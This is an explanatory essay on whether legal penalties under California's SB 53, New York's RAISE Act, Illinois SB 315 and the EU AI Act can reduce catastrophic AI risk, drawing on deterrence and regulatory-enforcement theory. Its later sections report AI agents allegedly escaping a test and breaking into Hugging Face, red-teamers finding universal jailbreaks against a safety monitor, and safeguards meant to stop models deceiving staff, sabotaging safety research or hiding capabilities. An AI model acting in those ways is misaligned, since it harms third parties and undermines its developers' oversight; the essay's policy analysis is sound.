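# Whether sanctions can address catastrophic AI risk

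## The question, and how a penalty is supposed to prevent harm

A sanction is a penalty that the state imposes for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each attached sanctions to safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules concern catastrophic risk, the chance that such a model causes mass death, billions of dollars in damage or a lasting loss of human control. California was the first American state to pass such a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53.

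Whether these sanctions can prevent a catastrophe depends on what would cause one. A developer might knowingly break a safety rule, obey every rule but misjudge the danger, or intend to comply but fail through poor management, communication or oversight. Fines work by changing decisions, so their effect depends heavily on whether the catastrophe would result from a decision they could change.

### Two developers and a tenfold fine

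Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a new model. Alder's published safety plan requires a test of whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test would take six weeks and a competitor is close behind, so Alder's managers skip it and launch. Birch runs every test that the law and its own plan require, and its model passes them all. Three months later, Birch's model causes serious harm in a way that nobody at Birch had thought of and no test covered.

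Suppose the legislature multiplies the fine for breaking safety rules by ten. Alder's managers weighed an early launch against the cost of getting caught. That cost is now higher, so they may decide differently next time. Birch broke no rule, so it owes nothing under either fine. A larger fine might make Birch check its paperwork twice, but its engineers still wouldn't know what they had missed.

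Heavy penalties might still make Birch more careful in general, leading it to release models more slowly and do more research into what they can do. This is plausible if Birch is penalized for causing harm, however careful it was, but much less so if it is penalized only for breaking rules it already follows.

Alder has what can be called a compliance problem, in which the harm would not occur, or would be much less likely, if firms obeyed rules they are able to obey. Its breach is also a willful violation, a term that covers both knowingly breaking a rule and being reckless about whether one is breaking it. Birch faced a misunderstood hazard, a danger that a firm is trying to avoid but is wrong about, whether in its existence, its size or how it works. A company that scheduled the test and then lost track of it in a reorganization would fit neither description, and the effect of a fine on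 it is harder to predict.

In all of these cases, the question is about the developer's conduct. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen commits his own crimes, and nobody expects a fine on an AI company to deter him. His actions are relevant here only because the developer can guard against them by testing whether the model gives that kind of help, training it to refuse, and watching for people who try to get the help anyway.

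### When a fine deters

The usual account of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), *Crime and punishment*, treats policy against illegal conduct as an economic problem in which the public decides how much to spend on police and courts, how large the punishment should be, and what form it should take. The spending helps determine the probability that an offender is discovered and convicted. In this account, the offender weighs an offense as anyone would weigh a risky investment, and goes ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) treats a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100.

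A firm that calculates in this way (students of regulation call it an amoral calculator) will comply when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the state penalizes the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains from the breach.

Suppose the early launch is worth $50 million to Alder and the probability of a penalty is 10%. A probability that low is easy to reach, because the state has to learn about the skipped test, sue and win. If it has a 40% chance of learning about the test, then a 50% chance of suing and then a 50% chance of winning, the probability of a penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Alder would skip the test and launch if the fine were $1 million, an expected cost of $0.1 million, but would run the test if the fine were $1.2 billion, an expected cost of $120 million.

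Both amounts correspond to real laws. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales.

Alder becomes indifferent when the fine equals the gain divided by the probability, or $500 million. So the effect of a tenfold increase depends on where the fine starts. Raising it from $1 million to $10 million doesn't change Alder's decision, since the expected cost is still only $1 million. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion increases the expected cost from $10 million to $100 million, which is enough to deter Alder.

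Better detection is the other way to raise the expected cost, and it is often cheaper than bringing more cases to court. But it cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. Even if the state caught every breach, a $1 million fine would cost Alder only $1 million against a gain of $50 million. With a fine of $1.2 billion, a probability of just over 4% would make the expected fine exceed the gain. Fines can also accumulate where the limit applies to each violation separately. At a 10% probability, though, Alder would have to face more than 500 violations at $1 million each before the launch became unprofitable.

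A companion formula gives the size of the fine. If the aim is for a firm to commit a breach only when its gain exceeds the harm to everyone else, the fine should equal that harm divided by the probability of having to pay the fine. If skipping the test adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million. With a 10% probability of a penalty, the fine should then be $1 billion. The formula does not work for the worst outcomes, because there is no agreed price for a permanent loss of human control and no company could pay it.

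The deterrence condition also simplifies by treating a company as a single decision-maker that knows the rules and the odds. It omits consequences that the state does not set, such as lost customers, private lawsuits and the resignation of good staff. Those might matter more to a rich company than the fine, so a small fine that triggers them could deter more than its size suggests. Still, the condition is a fair test of whether a penalty can deter a firm like Alder. It does not fit Birch, which committed no breach and so had no gain from one to weigh against a penalty.

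### From one firm to the whole risk

The value of penalties overall therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from companies behaving like Alder, and on how far penalties change what such companies do. Call the fraction by which sanctions reduce the risk from a given cause its responsiveness. If *s* is a cause's share of the total risk and *r* is its responsiveness, then

fall in total risk = sum over all causes of (*s* × *r*)

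If willful violation accounts for 20% of the risk and penalties halve that part without affecting the rest, total risk falls by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If willful violation accounts for 70%, the same penalties reduce total risk by 35%. Two people who agree about how companies respond to penalties could therefore still differ by a factor of 3.5 in how much they expect penalties to reduce total risk.

The other causes can add to the sum. In an invented example, willful violation makes up 20% of the risk with a responsiveness of one half, misunderstood hazards make up 50% with a responsiveness of one tenth, and organizational failure makes up 30% with a responsiveness of three tenths. The contributions are 10%, 5% and 9%, for a total of 24%. More than half of the benefit comes from firms that never meant to break a rule, so it is not enough to ask how often developers cheat.

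Responsiveness can also be negative. If the prospect of a fine leads a company's lawyers to discourage engineers from writing down their worries, the penalty makes some hazards harder to find, and the risk from those hazards grows.

People who disagree about the danger also disagree about how much of it each cause accounts for and how much a penalty would reduce it. Someone who thinks disaster would follow from risks developers knowingly take will attribute a large share to willful violation, and will usually think a stiff enough penalty can deter it. Someone who expects the disaster to come as a surprise will attribute a small share to willful violation and doubt that a fine does much about the rest. The effect of a penalty is hardest to estimate for people who worry mainly about badly run organizations, since a fine might push a board to hire better managers or might simply take money from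 a firm that was already trying. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the shares.

Adding the shares also works only if each disaster has a single cause, and accidents often have several. For example, if 30 of 100 equally likely disasters require only a willful violation, 50 require only a misunderstood hazard, and 20 require both, then willful violation contributes to 50 and misunderstanding to 70. These total 120 because the 20 are counted twice. If penalties halved each cause independently, adding the shares would give 60 disasters prevented. The correct figure is 55: 15 of the first 30, 25 of the 50, and 15 of the 20 that require both, since removing either cause prevents those. The error is modest here, but it grows with the overlap. When a disaster has several causes, there may also be no answer to which one was "the" cause.

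### What the penalties now on the books punish

The deterrence condition depends on both the size of a penalty and the conduct that triggers it. The American laws have a good deal in common in the conduct they penalize.

SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its penalties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

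- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" already leaves some of Birch's problem outside the definition.

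The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is the developer's own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten topics that the plan must address, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the protection of unreleased models from theft and the risks of using a model inside the company. It sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer may also change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Alder can therefore remove the inconvenient test from its plan before launching and have no breach to hide, an option that the simple deterrence condition does not include. Punishing companies for breaking their promises gives them some reason to promise less, although a company that visibly weakens its plan has to explain the change publicly.

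Under the Act, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. The Act sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe, but a developer whose model caused one of the kind the Act defines would have to report it within 15 days. A developer that had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time would owe no penalty under the Act, though people it had harmed could still sue under other law.

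This design is sensible because a company can be fined for skipping a test while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. A fine for the catastrophe itself comes afterward and may be far more than the company can pay. But the value of fining companies for skipping a test depends on whether it is the right test.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that became law in December 2025 went further by also prohibiting deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and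 a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The current penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), covers the same failures as SB 53 and gives private citizens no right to sue under the Act. A separate section on registration, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), adds a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer operates without filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact.

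Illinois became the third state to adopt the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit, which bears on the probability of detection. Under SB 315, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with its duties and to assess its internal controls. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on what it finds. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty. An unfavorable audit carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer violated its framework. If a firm has lost track of its own safeguards, the audit may do more good than the threat of a fine.

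The EU's law comes closest to punishing unsafe conduct as such. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the duties of companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most powerful models. They must test those models, keep them secure, report serious incidents, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A developer that wrote a weak plan and followed it faithfully could therefore still be in breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that infringes these duties "intentionally or negligently", where negligence means failing to take the care the law requires. The Commission can therefore fine Alder, and it may be able to fine a company that forgot its own test. It cannot fine Birch if Birch took proper care and proper care would have missed the danger.

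| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework; misleading statements |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Failing to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework; misleading statements |
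| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Failing to publish, report, follow the developer's own framework or have an independent audit; misleading statements |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Duties since August 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of duties, including the duty to mitigate systemic risks; refusing the Commission information, access or measures it has requested |

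## Why firms break safety rules, and what each kind needs from a regulator

The deterrence condition fits a company that weighs the gain from a breach against its likely cost. Researchers who studied factory, farm and pollution inspectors at work found that many breaches happen for other reasons. The best-known account, Robert Kagan and John Scholz's *The Criminology of the Corporation and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), divides firms into three types by their reasons for breaking rules and gives the regulator a different role for each.

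### Three types of firm and three roles for the regulator

*Managing Discretion* (Black, 2001), a review of research on how officials enforce regulations, describes the three types of firms that break rules. Amoral calculators, such as Alder, care only about profit. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* describes deterrence as a way to make compliance the best choice for such "amoral subjects".

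Political citizens usually obey the law, because they agree with its aims or because it is the law, but they may break a rule they consider arbitrary or unreasonable. Organizationally incompetent firms also intend to obey, but they have weak internal controls or don't know the law well enough. Black suggests adding a small fourth group, firms that break rules out of hostility to the regulator even when they gain nothing by it.

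A regulator dealing with a calculator should act as a police officer, who looks for breaches and punishes them. With a political citizen, it should act as a politician, who explains the rule, listens to objections and changes the rule if the objections are good. With an incompetent firm, it should act as a consultant, who works out why the firm failed, finds the weak points in its controls and suggests affordable ways to fix them.

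The American AI laws mainly prepare the state for the first of these jobs, though the annual audit in Illinois is close to what a consultant would do.

A regulator that treats every firm as the same type will handle the other types badly. Calculators will exploit a regulator that only persuades and advises. Penalties will alienate firms that were trying to comply, and an incompetent firm won't learn how to do better from either punishment or persuasion. Kagan and Scholz therefore advised inspectors to choose among the three roles case by case, and to switch roles as their understanding of a case changed.

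The studies in Black's review mostly found political citizens and incompetent firms, and few calculators. That would count against relying on fines, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because much of it is inspectors' opinions of the firms they visit. A 1983 study by Richardson and colleagues, which Black cites, found that officers who preferred to cooperate with firms tended to blame breaches on causes that cooperation could fix. The British studies also dealt mainly with pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector may visit the same site for years.

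Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, reputedly said that 20% of firms comply with any regulation automatically, 5% try to evade it, and the other 75% comply as long as they expect the government to catch the 5%. The Cato Institute (2024) describes how this rule of thumb took hold among scholars of regulation. If Bowles was right, a fine on Alder changes Alder's behavior and also reassures more willing companies that they won't lose business to a cheat.

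The percentages don't carry over to AI. *Building Better Compliance* argues that they are unlikely to hold for every industry, rule or period, and that more firms will resist when breaches are hard to detect and compliance is expensive. Both conditions plausibly hold when a private company skips a test while racing to release its next model. There are also so few frontier developers that a single calculator would be a large share of the industry.

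### The firm that breaks no rule

Birch ran every required test and still released a harmful model. It fits none of Kagan and Scholz's three types, which explain why firms violate rules, because it complied with them all. A regulator acting as a police officer would find nothing to punish, one acting as a politician would have no objection to answer, and one acting as a consultant might find Birch's controls in good order.

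Robert Baldwin, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, classified firms differently, by whether they mean well and whether they are well informed. He set out this classification in *Why Rules Don't Work* (1990) and developed it in *Rules and Government* (1995). Black matches Baldwin's well-intentioned and well-informed firms with the political citizens, and his well-intentioned but ill-informed firms with the organizationally incompetent.

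Birch means well and lacks information, so Baldwin's scheme puts it in the same category as a company that has never read the law. Black's description of the ill-informed firm covers poor knowledge of the law and weak controls, but not dangers that are unknown to everyone. These problems need different remedies. A firm that doesn't know the rule can read it. A firm that doesn't know about a danger a competitor has already found can learn about it from the competitor or the regulator. If nobody has found the danger, no adviser can tell Birch about it, so somebody has to do research.

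Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, account better for Birch because they start from what the regulator is trying to achieve. They divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to deal with it, applying them, assessing the results, and changing the approach if the results are poor. The first task includes detecting harmful conduct that breaks no rule. On this view, a regulator needs to know how far it would still be from its goal if every firm complied.

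Baldwin and Black's main example is sea fishing. Britain limited how much fish a boat could land, and some crews stayed within their quota by throwing fish back into the sea. The fish were already dead, so a boat could obey the rule without saving them. Crews also thought it unnatural to throw away good fish, which gave them a reason to land the extra catch secretly and leave it out of their reports. Baldwin and Black point out that false reports would make it harder for the regulator to see how well the quotas were working.

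An AI regulator could make the same mistake by only counting how many developers follow their safety plans. It would also need to collect cases where a developer followed its plan and something still went wrong, and use them to change the required tests. Baldwin and Black doubt that the usual enforcement methods would prompt a regulator to do this. Systems built around punishing breaches direct attention to compliance. Risk-based regulation, which sends inspectors where the assessed risks are highest, tends to focus on familiar risks and can miss new ones.

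Their approach gives the regulator a good reason to look for Birch's problem but little help in finding it. The methods they discuss include surveys and random inspections. These work for an undeclared catch because an inspector who opens the hold will recognize it, but an inspector at Birch could observe the dangerous behavior and see nothing wrong with it.

### Sorting AI disasters by what the developer expected

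The nearest counterpart for AI is *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies harms by who caused them and whether they did so deliberately. Its "societal-scale" harms are a broader group than the catastrophes in SB 53. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) takes the more common approach of sorting risks by the kind of harm, into 13 categories. Sorting by harm is useful for deciding what to test for. *TASRA*'s approach is more useful for deciding whom to fine, since the same harm can result from greed in one company and an honest mistake in another.

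They arrange their classes as a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the class is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference".

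The remaining two classes cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. Critch and Russell illustrate each of the first four classes with at least one invented story, and these stories show how closely the classes match the types of firm.

One of the "bigger than expected" stories closely matches Birch. A company builds a chatbot that advises people about stress, tests it for six months and finds that users benefit. It then releases a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. The bot often suggests getting away from whatever is causing the stress. When a whole group of friends receives that advice, they take it more seriously, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed this because it never recruited groups of friends.

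In another story in the same class, a company generates hate speech to train a moderation tool and accidentally leaks it. The company knew the material was harmful, so its failure to contain it looks more like organizational incompetence. The class therefore covers at least two types of firm, one that needed better testing and one that needed better containment.

"Worse than expected" also fits Birch. In one story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about the people they are writing to. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes distrustful, though the company didn't intend this. A political citizen could also fall into this class if it dropped a test it sincerely but wrongly considered useless.

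The calculator belongs to the class Critch and Russell call "willful indifference." In their example, X-corp's automated system learns that it can gain users by getting them to create problems for each other that only X-corp's products can solve. Employees complain, but X-corp keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Outside auditors find no fault, because the system is too opaque to analyze and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. X-corp therefore behaves like Alder without breaking a rule. A fine could affect X-corp only after legislators required systems that auditors can understand.

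A company can also move from one class to another. Critch and Russell observe that employees may notice a harm that is bigger or worse than expected, but a company already making money will find it hard to change course unless it faces some chance of exposure or outside intervention. If one of Birch's engineers had discovered the danger a week before launch and her managers had ignored her, Birch would have become much more like Alder that week. A penalty could have affected how the managers responded to her warning.

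Critch and Russell's proposed remedies follow a similar division. For harms that are bigger or worse than expected, they mostly discuss professional standards and technical research, such as work on AI systems that predict and limit their own effects. For willful indifference, they turn to industry standards, audits and law. For the first class of harm, where no single group is responsible, they want institutions that can monitor how the systems of many companies interact. Fines would be hard to use there because there may be no obvious company to fine.

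### One missing test and four developers

Suppose four developers each release a model without running a test that would have revealed a dangerous capability. One of them, Alder, skips its test for biological weapons capabilities to launch early.

Cedar is a political citizen. Its published plan promises the same test, but its safety staff think the questions are now too easy to reveal anything about a modern model. They skip the test and don't update the plan.

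Elm is organizationally incompetent. It scheduled the test but lost track of it in a reorganization. Birch ran all its tests, but its model has a dangerous capability that none of them covered.

| Developer | Heavier fine | Persuasion | Technical help | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (amoral calculator) | Works if the expected fine exceeds the gain | Gives Alder time to launch | Helps if it makes the test quicker | Helps if it produces a quicker test |
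| Cedar (political citizen) | Gets the test run, but may get it removed from the next plan | Works if one side has the better argument | Little effect | Can settle whether the test is useful |
| Elm (organizationally incompetent) | May lead the board to improve its management | Little effect, since Elm already agrees | Works if Elm acts on the advice | Little effect, since the test already exists |
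| Birch (misunderstood hazard) | No breach to fine; a penalty for the harm itself might make it more cautious | Little effect | Works only if someone else knows of the danger | Works if it finds the danger in time |

Technical help can make even Alder easier to deter. Alder stood to gain $50 million by launching early, and deterring it took a fine of more than $500 million. Suppose a government laboratory offers to run the six-week test in one week. If the gain from launching early is proportional to the time saved, skipping the test is now worth only about $8.3 million, and a fine of just over $83 million is enough. Research that led to a faster test would have the same effect. Persuasion would achieve much less, because Alder could agree to a meeting, promise to consider the regulator's concerns, and launch before the meeting.

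A fine would probably make Cedar run the test once, but Cedar could then drop it from its plan, as SB 53 allows. A regulator acting as a politician might explain that the old questions are still useful for comparing this year's model with last year's, or it might agree that they are useless and ask for something harder. Technical help adds little, because Cedar knows how to run the test. If the two sides can't agree, researchers could check whether models that score well on the questions help amateurs in the laboratory, and the results might show that Cedar is right.

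Elm needs someone to discover that nobody has been responsible for the test since the reorganization, and to make sure that nobody can approve a launch without a test result. A fine might push Elm's directors to hire such a person, but they could hire another lawyer instead. Persuading Elm that the test matters wouldn't help, since Elm scheduled the test itself. Research might produce a better test, but Elm could fail to keep someone responsible for that one too.

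John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, takes a harsher view of firms like Elm. Baldwin and Black report that in his later work he recommends negotiating with virtuous firms, deterring rational ones, and stopping incompetent ones from operating, for example by revoking their licences. Stopping them makes more sense as the stakes rise. A consultant can reasonably be patient with a restaurant that keeps poor records, but the same patience is harder to justify with a company that may be about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

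An outside adviser who knew only the same tests would be of little help to Birch. If a competitor had already seen the danger, technical help would mean telling Birch what the competitor had learned, which could be quick and cheap. Otherwise, the only useful remedy in Birch's row is research, which might take years and might find something else. If a regulator urged Birch to be careful in the meantime, Birch would sincerely agree but still not know what to guard against.

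### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a regulator mistakes Alder for Elm, it will send advisers to a company that already understood what it was doing, and Alder will still get its launch. Other developers will see that skipping a test goes unpunished, and those that were complying on the condition that cheats were caught may stop.

A regulator that mistakes Elm or Cedar for Alder loses information. Baldwin and Black describe a British government department that tried to stop farmers from ploughing up uncultivated land without permission. Prosecutions under vague laws led to bitter litigation and lost the department the cooperation of the National Farmers' Union and of farmers generally, which made it hard to advise or educate them. An AI regulator depends even more on what developers tell it, because very little of their work is visible from outside, and developers will admit less if they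 expect a lawsuit after every admission.

The mistakes involving Birch are harder to notice. After Birch's accident, a legislature might raise the fine for skipping tests and think it had solved the problem. Every developer could then comply while the next unknown danger went unexamined. A regulator might also make the opposite mistake, accepting that Alder's breach arose from scientific uncertainty and funding more research into biological risks. Alder already had a test for those risks, and the research would give Alder another reason to delay running it.

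A simple calculation shows how a regulator might choose when it can't tell Alder from Elm. Let *q* be the probability that the developer is a calculator, *L* the cost of helping a calculator when it should have paid a fine, and *H* the cost of fining an incompetent firm when it needed help. Fining has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *H*

or, rearranged, when *q* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *L*). If wrongly helping a calculator is nine times as costly as wrongly fining an incompetent firm, the regulator should fine whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is dealing with a calculator. If the two mistakes are equally costly, it should fine only above 50%.

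When the risk is catastrophic, both *L* and *H* can be very large. A calculator that escapes punishment may go on to cause a disaster. But if a fine on Elm leads every other developer to hide its mistakes, one of those hidden mistakes could cause one too. High stakes alone therefore don't make *L* larger than *H*. The regulator can also fine Elm and send in a consultant, which makes the choice less stark but may still discourage other developers from reporting their mistakes.

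Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) suggests a way for a regulator to act without knowing which type of firm it is dealing with. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally takes away the firm's licence. A willing firm never needs to face the harsher penalties, while a calculating firm complies because it knows the regulator can impose them.

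Baldwin and Black object that escalation may be the wrong approach to potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator may have to start near the top. Their objection is strong for Alder, whose first breach might lead to a disaster, and weaker for a late report or an incomplete document. Escalation also requires repeated dealings with the firm, so that each side can respond to the other. It would also be difficult under California's SB 53, which doesn't license developers and so gives the state no licence to revoke.

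### Where the types break down

Real companies are less consistent than Alder and Elm. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that different divisions and levels of management in one firm can have different motives, and that a responsible firm can turn into a calculator within a month. The same person can care about both profit and social responsibility. Baldwin and Black cite research on nursing homes that casts doubt on whether the reasons for non-compliance are distinct.

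A company might fail to run a test for all of these reasons at once. A product manager might bring the launch forward to beat a competitor, the safety team might give in because it doubted the test, and the person who should have objected might have changed jobs the week before. A regulator could then ask which decisions would have been different if the fine had been larger, if someone had explained the test better, or if one named person had been responsible for it. That would be more useful than asking whether the company is a calculator or incompetent.

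The types therefore work better as descriptions of episodes than of companies. A developer with an excellent safety team can still make a calculating decision the night before a launch. In the formula for the fall in total risk, a cause's share of the risk should therefore be the share that comes from calculating decisions at any company, rather than the share that comes from companies with a bad reputation.

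Regulators may also misjudge large companies. Black reports that inspectors usually regard them as political citizens, because they have reputations to protect and the resources to comply. Large companies are also better at contesting penalties, so having few penalties doesn't show that they behave well. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian agencies used formal sanctions less when they oversaw a small number of similar firms and met with them often. An agency that dealt regularly with a handful of frontier developers would closely match that description. An attorney general who hears from a developer only after an incident would probably keep more distance, but would know less about why the test was missing.

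Companies can also influence the diagnosis. If regulators help incompetent firms and fine calculating ones, Alder has a reason to look incompetent. It can leave the test without an owner, send the reminders to someone who has left, and express regret when the regulator calls. A suspicious regulator might notice that all of Alder's lapses saved time and none delayed a launch. This is weak evidence, because people in a badly run company with a tight deadline also drop tasks that nobody is checking on. How a firm responds to being caught is better evidence. Elm would probably suspend the model until it had run the test, which is expensive to do just for show.

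A law can reduce the reward for this kind of pretense by punishing the lapse whatever its cause. SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own framework, without requiring proof that it meant to. The EU fines negligence as well as intent, which has a similar effect. But Elm is then punished too, and may become less willing to report its next mistake. Neither approach does much if Alder pretends to be Birch by avoiding any investigation that its rules don't require and that might produce bad news, because its files would then contain no warning that its managers could have ignored.

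## The view that disaster would come from risks developers knowingly take

California Attorney General Rob Bonta believes at least one real developer has behaved like Alder. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that its culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

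If developers in general behave as Bonta alleges, catastrophic AI risk is largely a compliance problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers know the main dangers and have described many of them in public.
2. They know precautions that would reduce those dangers, but the precautions take time.
3. Competition rewards a company that skips them.
4. The penalty for skipping them is small compared with the gain.
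5. Larger and more certain penalties would therefore make developers take more precautions.

### What developers already know

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes in advance what a dangerous model could do and sets two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a coding model. A model reaches Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

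Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in the system card that it had no definitive proof the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

Many people who build these models are worried too. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among its 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

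The signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary; the signers were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

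The letter is good evidence that people in the industry recognize a danger, but weaker evidence of a compliance problem. Its signers could want help slowing down without having broken any rule. They also say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up AI progress, so someone who expects the disaster to come as a surprise could sign the letter too.

### Precautions that cost time

OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took several teams months of work. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat one of them, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", tricks that each got forbidden material past the monitor on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours.

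OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the six jailbreaks because the model had other safeguards, and it said it would fix the jailbreaks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards as a whole reduced the risk enough. OpenAI may have been right, but it launched the model with known weaknesses in one safeguard and said so publicly. A fine for breaking safety rules would not affect such a decision unless some rule prohibited launching a model with a known universal jailbreak. Developers can therefore take a risk knowingly without committing a willful violation, so the argument for higher fines depends on how many dangerous decisions also break a rule.

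The system card also describes a precaution that OpenAI had not yet taken, which was to monitor its own use of the model in real time. The company checked customers' cybersecurity requests in real time but reviewed internal use only afterward, and it acknowledged that after-the-fact monitoring could not adequately prevent harm from internal use. The two systems look for different things, so OpenAI could not simply have reused its customer monitoring internally, but the idea of reviewing an action before it happens was already known.

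### Competition and the cost of going first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none did. After the July attack, Altman said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt.

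Competition can raise the penalty a legislature needs. Suppose Alder's early launch is worth $50 million if its rival runs the proper tests, but $70 million if the rival skips them, because Alder would then lose customers by waiting. With an expected penalty of $60 million, Alder will test if it thinks its rival will test, and skip the test if it thinks its rival won't. An expected penalty of more than $70 million makes testing the better choice in both cases. If the chance of having to pay is 10%, the fine must exceed $700 million, compared with $500 million when Alder's gain is $50 million.

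This favors sanctions, because a penalty that also applies to the rival makes Alder less afraid of waiting. Alder may then comply even if a penalty on Alder alone would not have been enough. The effect is lost if the rival operates in a country without such a penalty, since Alder then has to assume that the rival will skip the test.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework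 as requiring them for any model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity.

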